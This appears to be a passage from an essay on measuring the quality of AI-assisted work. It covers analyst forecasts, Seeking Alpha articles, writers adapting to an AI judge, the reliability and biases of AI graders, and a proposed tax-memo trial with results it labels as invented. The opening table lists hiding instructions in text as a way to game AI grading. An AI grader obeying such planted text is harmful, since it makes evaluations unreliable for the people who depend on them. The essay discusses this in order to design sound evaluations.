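| Acceptance by a responsible reviewer | Whether someone who has to live with the work will use it | Differences in strictness between reviewers | High, but often part of normal work | Pick a lenient reviewer or approve their own work |
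| Use or sales | Whether people want it | Mistakes that users don't notice | Low | Marketing, low prices, fake ratings |
| Later outcomes | Whether the work turned out to be right or useful | The role of luck and other causes | Low, but slow | Take only easy cases |
| Rework and defects | How much trouble the work causes other people | Defects that nobody finds | Moderate, because people have to log their time | Leave defects unreported |
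| Formal checks | Whether the work meets an exact specification | Whether the specification is right or worth meeting | Low per item, sometimes high to set up | Write code that passes the tests and does little else |
| Grading by AI | Roughly what an expert would say | Errors that the grader would also make | Very low | Write at length, imitate AI style, hide instructions in the text |

Later outcomes are among the hardest measures of quality to fake, because a forecast is right or wrong however well it reads. But a firm has to wait for them, and by the time it knows how last year's work turned out, it may be using a different AI model.

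### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

Stock analysts write reports that forecast companies' earnings per share, so anyone can later compare the forecasts with the actual figures. In December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data to analysts, launched Mercury, an AI tool that answers questions about the data and produces charts and slides. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. The revised version of September 2026 covers 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams between January 2022 and October 2024. The comparison controls for lasting differences between analysts and anything that affected a particular company or brokerage in a given year.

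After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis than one would otherwise expect. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. Someone who graded the reports for thoroughness and speed would have concluded that AI had improved them.

The forecasts got worse. Xue and colleagues score each one against recent forecasts for the same company:

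accuracy = (median error of recent forecasts − this forecast's error) / standard deviation of those errors.

Accuracy fell by 0.157 on this scale. The average forecast in the sample scored 0.435, meaning it beat the median of the previous 90 days, so the loss is about a third of that lead. The first version of the paper reported that forecast errors rose by 59%, but it measured errors in dollars per share, so the two figures aren't comparable.

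The researchers think analysts had more information than they could combine into one number. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet contained more conflicting signals, and reports with more of them had less accurate forecasts. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. For the others, the change was mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

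The positive and negative signals in the reports did not become worse at predicting earnings, as they should have if AI had been filling the reports with errors. The text was also no more repetitive than before. The fastest reports did not lose more accuracy than the others, which is evidence against analysts skipping review to save time.

Xue and colleagues also gave a statistical model the signals from each report, the company's past results and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its predictions were no less accurate for the later FactSet reports. The researchers take this as evidence that the information was sound and people struggled to process it. But the model's accuracy probably comes mostly from the past results and other analysts' forecasts, so it might have stayed accurate even if the signals in the reports had become worse.

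The study also can't show who used Mercury, only who cited FactSet, which analysts use for many other things. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled after the launch, and analysts may have turned to it when a company was hard to forecast. Reports that cited FactSet's competitors showed no similar change, so a general shift in how analysts use data is an unlikely explanation.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the ban reduced forecast accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mostly saved analysts time on routine work, while Mercury gave them more to read. That would explain the conflicting results, though the studies also differ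 in country and period.

### What readers did and what prices did next

Measuring how readers react to an article is much quicker than measuring how its advice turns out. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analysis of shares. The proportion of AI-assisted articles rose from 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT came out, then fell steeply when the site began enforcing a ban in 2023. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and this also reversed after the ban.

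Readers seemed to get less from the AI articles. Trading in a share rose by 15.6% just after a human article about it, but by only 8.0% after an AI one. AI articles also drew fewer comments, and editors chose fewer of them as picks. AI articles by people with at least 18 months on the site moved the market more than those by people who had joined soon after ChatGPT's launch. This may be because experienced authors knew more, or because they already had followers.

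The total effect looks better than the average. A mediocre article about a company that nobody else covers can help investors more than a good one about Apple. The share of companies with any coverage on the site rose from about 40% to 47% at the peak of AI use, and many of the newly covered companies were small ones that analysts had neglected. Shares also became 5 to 6% easier to trade, by the study's measure of liquidity.

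Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, examined how share prices moved after articles appeared on the same site. A highly bullish AI article preceded a gain of about 0.35% over the following week, with no later reversal. The opinions in other articles didn't predict returns, so the AI articles were better by this measure.

The two findings can both be right. If investors act immediately on a good human article, the price has already adjusted, so the article predicts nothing about next week's return. An equally good AI article that investors ignore at first does predict later returns, because the price adjusts over the following days. Authors were also 22% more likely to use AI for a company they hadn't covered in the past six months, and used it more for companies with little news. Share prices for such companies may adjust slowly regardless of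 who writes about them.

Reactions are also a weak measure of quality. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) found that detailed articles gave better advice over the medium and long term but seemed to draw a weaker immediate response. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts before they appear, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI posts preceded surges in trading and more volatile prices. Anyone who measured quality by trading volume would rate those posts highly.

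The earnings forecasts in the FactSet study are a better test of quality than trading or returns, because a company's earnings don't depend much on whether investors believed the report.

### Writing for an AI judge

The choice of grader can also change the work, because people adapt to whoever will judge it. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 people online in November 2024 to write captions for 20 photographs. They told a random half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the other half that a graduate student would. Everyone saw the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Afterwards, GPT-4o and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9.

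| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote 0.278 standard deviations more. They also pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used AI or some other outside help. ChatGPT gave them lower grades on average, while the human graders gave them slightly higher ones.

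Once length is accounted for, the human grades and ChatGPT's grades both put the ChatGPT group behind. The human grades rose by about one point with every extra 100 characters, so the group's 22 extra characters should have raised its score by about 0.22 points. Its score was only 0.10 points higher, which puts it roughly 0.12 points behind at any given length. ChatGPT's grades rose half as much with length and put the group about 0.38 points behind. Almog and colleagues estimate that quality at a given length was 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, depending on the grader and the prompt.

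It is debatable whether the extra words make the captions worse. If they described more of the photograph, they were part of the quality, and adjusting for length removes a real improvement. They are a drawback, though, if a reader has to get through them to find out what the picture shows. The length-adjusted figure suits a workplace where readers are short of time better than, say, a photo archive that people search by keyword.

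Almog and colleagues can rule out that people expected ChatGPT to be more lenient, because the same share of captions earned a bonus in both groups. They suggest that people care more about a human's approval. Participants with a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 out of 5, against 4.09 for those judged by ChatGPT). Participants may also have thought a person would prefer concise writing, but they would have been mistaken, since the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

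Grading cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduate students, so employers have an obvious reason to switch. An employer who first tests an AI grader on old work won't see this effect, because people wrote that work for a human grader.

### Paying for originality

The grading criteria matter too. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two experiments, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and one in which 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. They gave a random half of each group an assistant based on GPT-5 mini. Separately, they told a random half that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and the rest that bonuses would depend on technical quality, such as clear organisation.

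They measured variety by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning or style, then calculating how similar each text was to the others in its group. They used seven such conversions because none is standard. A grader who reads one pitch at a time can't measure variety, since each pitch may look fine even if they all say nearly the same thing.

Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of the seven measures. They also kept less of the AI's wording. In their typical pitch, 67% of the three-word phrases came from the AI, compared with 87% for people rewarded for technical quality. The stories showed a similar pattern, but the difference in variety wasn't statistically significant.

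People rewarded for originality didn't stop using AI. Most participants with AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and those drafts were very similar. The final versions were more varied, apparently because people rewrote the drafts, but on most measures they were still less varied than work by people without AI. Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

So an employer can get more variety from the same tool by changing what it rewards. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding originality gets better pitches, because nobody tested whether they would sell more cameras, and technical quality was slightly lower. Competition may also explain part of the effect, since only the top entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the other bonus.

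### How far to trust an AI grader

Jo and Raghavan used an AI model to grade technical quality, as many researchers now do. The usual test of an AI grader is whether it agrees with experts as much as they agree with one another, and recent models often pass. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. For a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was 0.43.

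*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's judgments matched those of individual experts on 68% of their comparisons between research reports, while two experts agreed on 58%. The test used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts did the same grading task as AI graders without seeing the AI's answers, and the AI's judgments again matched the experts' about as often as the experts' matched each other.

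Passing this test makes an AI about as good as one expert, which may not be good enough. Suppose each expert's score is a view that all experts share plus some random error of their own. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.57, then one expert's scores have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with the shared view. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is 0.59/√0.57, or 0.78. The average of three experts does better, at

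√(3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57)) ≈ 0.89.

Asking the same AI three times wouldn't help nearly as much, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

AI graders also seem worse at judging whether the content is right. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts less than they agreed with one another, although the experts also found it hard to judge. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. The correlation was 0.77 for verdict consistency but only 0.45 for factual consistency. AI makes well-written but unsound work more common, so experts should spend their limited grading time on soundness and leave organisation and style to AI graders.

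AI graders' taste is another problem. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI graders preferred longer answers, preferred AI text to human text, and overlooked factual errors. A preference for length is a bias only if it is stronger than that of good human graders, and in the caption experiment people rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore compares the preferences of twelve AI graders with those of humans.

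Researchers disagree about whether models favour their own writing in particular. *PRIMEAPE* found that most of the graders it tested favoured text from their own model or model family more than the judgments of human graders and unrelated AI graders would predict. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalysed an earlier study, found that models favoured AI text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, using a grader from a different company won't remove the bias towards AI text.

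In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI graders gave the same text lower scores when its label named an AI model than when it named a person. Researchers should therefore hide the author's identity from AI graders as well as human ones.

These biases could have affected Jo and Raghavan's quality scores. People rewarded for technical quality kept more of the AI's wording, so an AI grader biased toward AI text would have given them higher scores. That could partly explain why people rewarded for originality scored slightly lower on quality. As a check, a human also graded 40 of the stories, but none of the pitches, where the difference in AI wording was measured most clearly.

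### A test that a team could run

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether bookkeepers using AI can write tax memos as well as its tax specialists. It has 20 bookkeepers, 20 specialists, and 400 client questions that need a memo.

1. Before starting, the firm defines a good memo as one that a partner would sign without changing the conclusion.
2. It randomly gives each person ten questions, and randomly picks five of the ten for them to answer with AI. Because it assigns the questions first, nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI, as METR's developers did. Everyone gets the same tool, the same practice with it, and the same information about who will grade the memos.
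3. The AI also answers 100 of the questions alone, from the same instructions. The firm saves everything the AI writes for each participant too, so that it can see whether people improved the drafts or spoiled them.
4. The firm puts all the memos into one template, removes the names, and mixes in 50 memos that partners signed in earlier years. An outside tax specialist grades each memo, and a second specialist grades a fifth of them to show how often the two agree. Both also guess which memos involved AI. If they usually guess right, the grading wasn't really blind.
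5. To allow for inconsistent grading, the firm divides each acceptance rate by the rate for the old memos, as METR did with human patches.
6. It records the author's time, then the specialist's time to review and repair the memo until a partner signs it.
7. It reports the worst tenth and the best tenth of memos as well as the average. For tax advice the worst tenth matters most, because one bad memo can cost more than several excellent ones save. A firm that writes advertising slogans and uses only its favourite would care most about the best.
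8. A year later, it counts the memos that turned out to be wrong, for instance because the tax authority rejected the client's return.

Grading 550 memos at half an hour each, and a fifth of them a second time, takes 330 hours. An AI could grade them all for a few dollars, while specialists grade a random sample from every group. If the AI scores AI-assisted memos higher than the specialists do but scores the others the same as they do, the firm can correct for the difference.

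Here are some invented results. Graders accepted 80% of the old memos, so the adjusted rate is the raw rate divided by 0.8.

| | Accepted | Adjusted | Author's hours | Specialist's hours for review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists without AI | 72% | 90% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialists with AI | 76% | 95% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Bookkeepers without AI | 40% | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| Bookkeepers with AI | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
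| AI alone | 60% | 75% | 0 | 3 |

AI shrinks the gap between specialists and bookkeepers from 32 points to 8 before adjustment. With 100 memos in each group, the margin of error on that 24-point change is about 18 points, so the gap probably did narrow. The margin on the remaining 8 points is about 12, so the firm can't tell whether bookkeepers with AI have caught up. (Both margins treat the memos as independent. They would be somewhat different in practice, because memos by the same person tend to resemble one another.)

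The last row changes what the firm should do. A bookkeeper spends an hour and a half improving the AI's draft, but this saves the specialist only half an hour. The firm would do better to send the AI's draft straight to the specialist, unless a specialist's hour costs more than three times a bookkeeper's. Without that row, the firm might have credited the bookkeepers with work that was mostly the AI's.

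The choice is then between having a specialist write the memo with AI, which takes 3.5 hours including review, and having one only review and repair the AI's draft, which takes 3 hours. Suppose that a year later 1% of the memos written the first way and 3% of those written the second way turn out to be seriously wrong. The extra half hour per memo then prevents one serious error in every 50 memos, so preventing each error takes 25 hours of specialists' time, which would be well worth it for most tax disputes.

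But with 100 memos, the difference between 1% and 3% is only two memos, which could easily be chance. The firm would need to keep randomly choosing between the two methods in its ordinary work, and counting errors, until it had a few thousand memos. It should also record which model wrote each draft, because it will probably change models before the count is finished.
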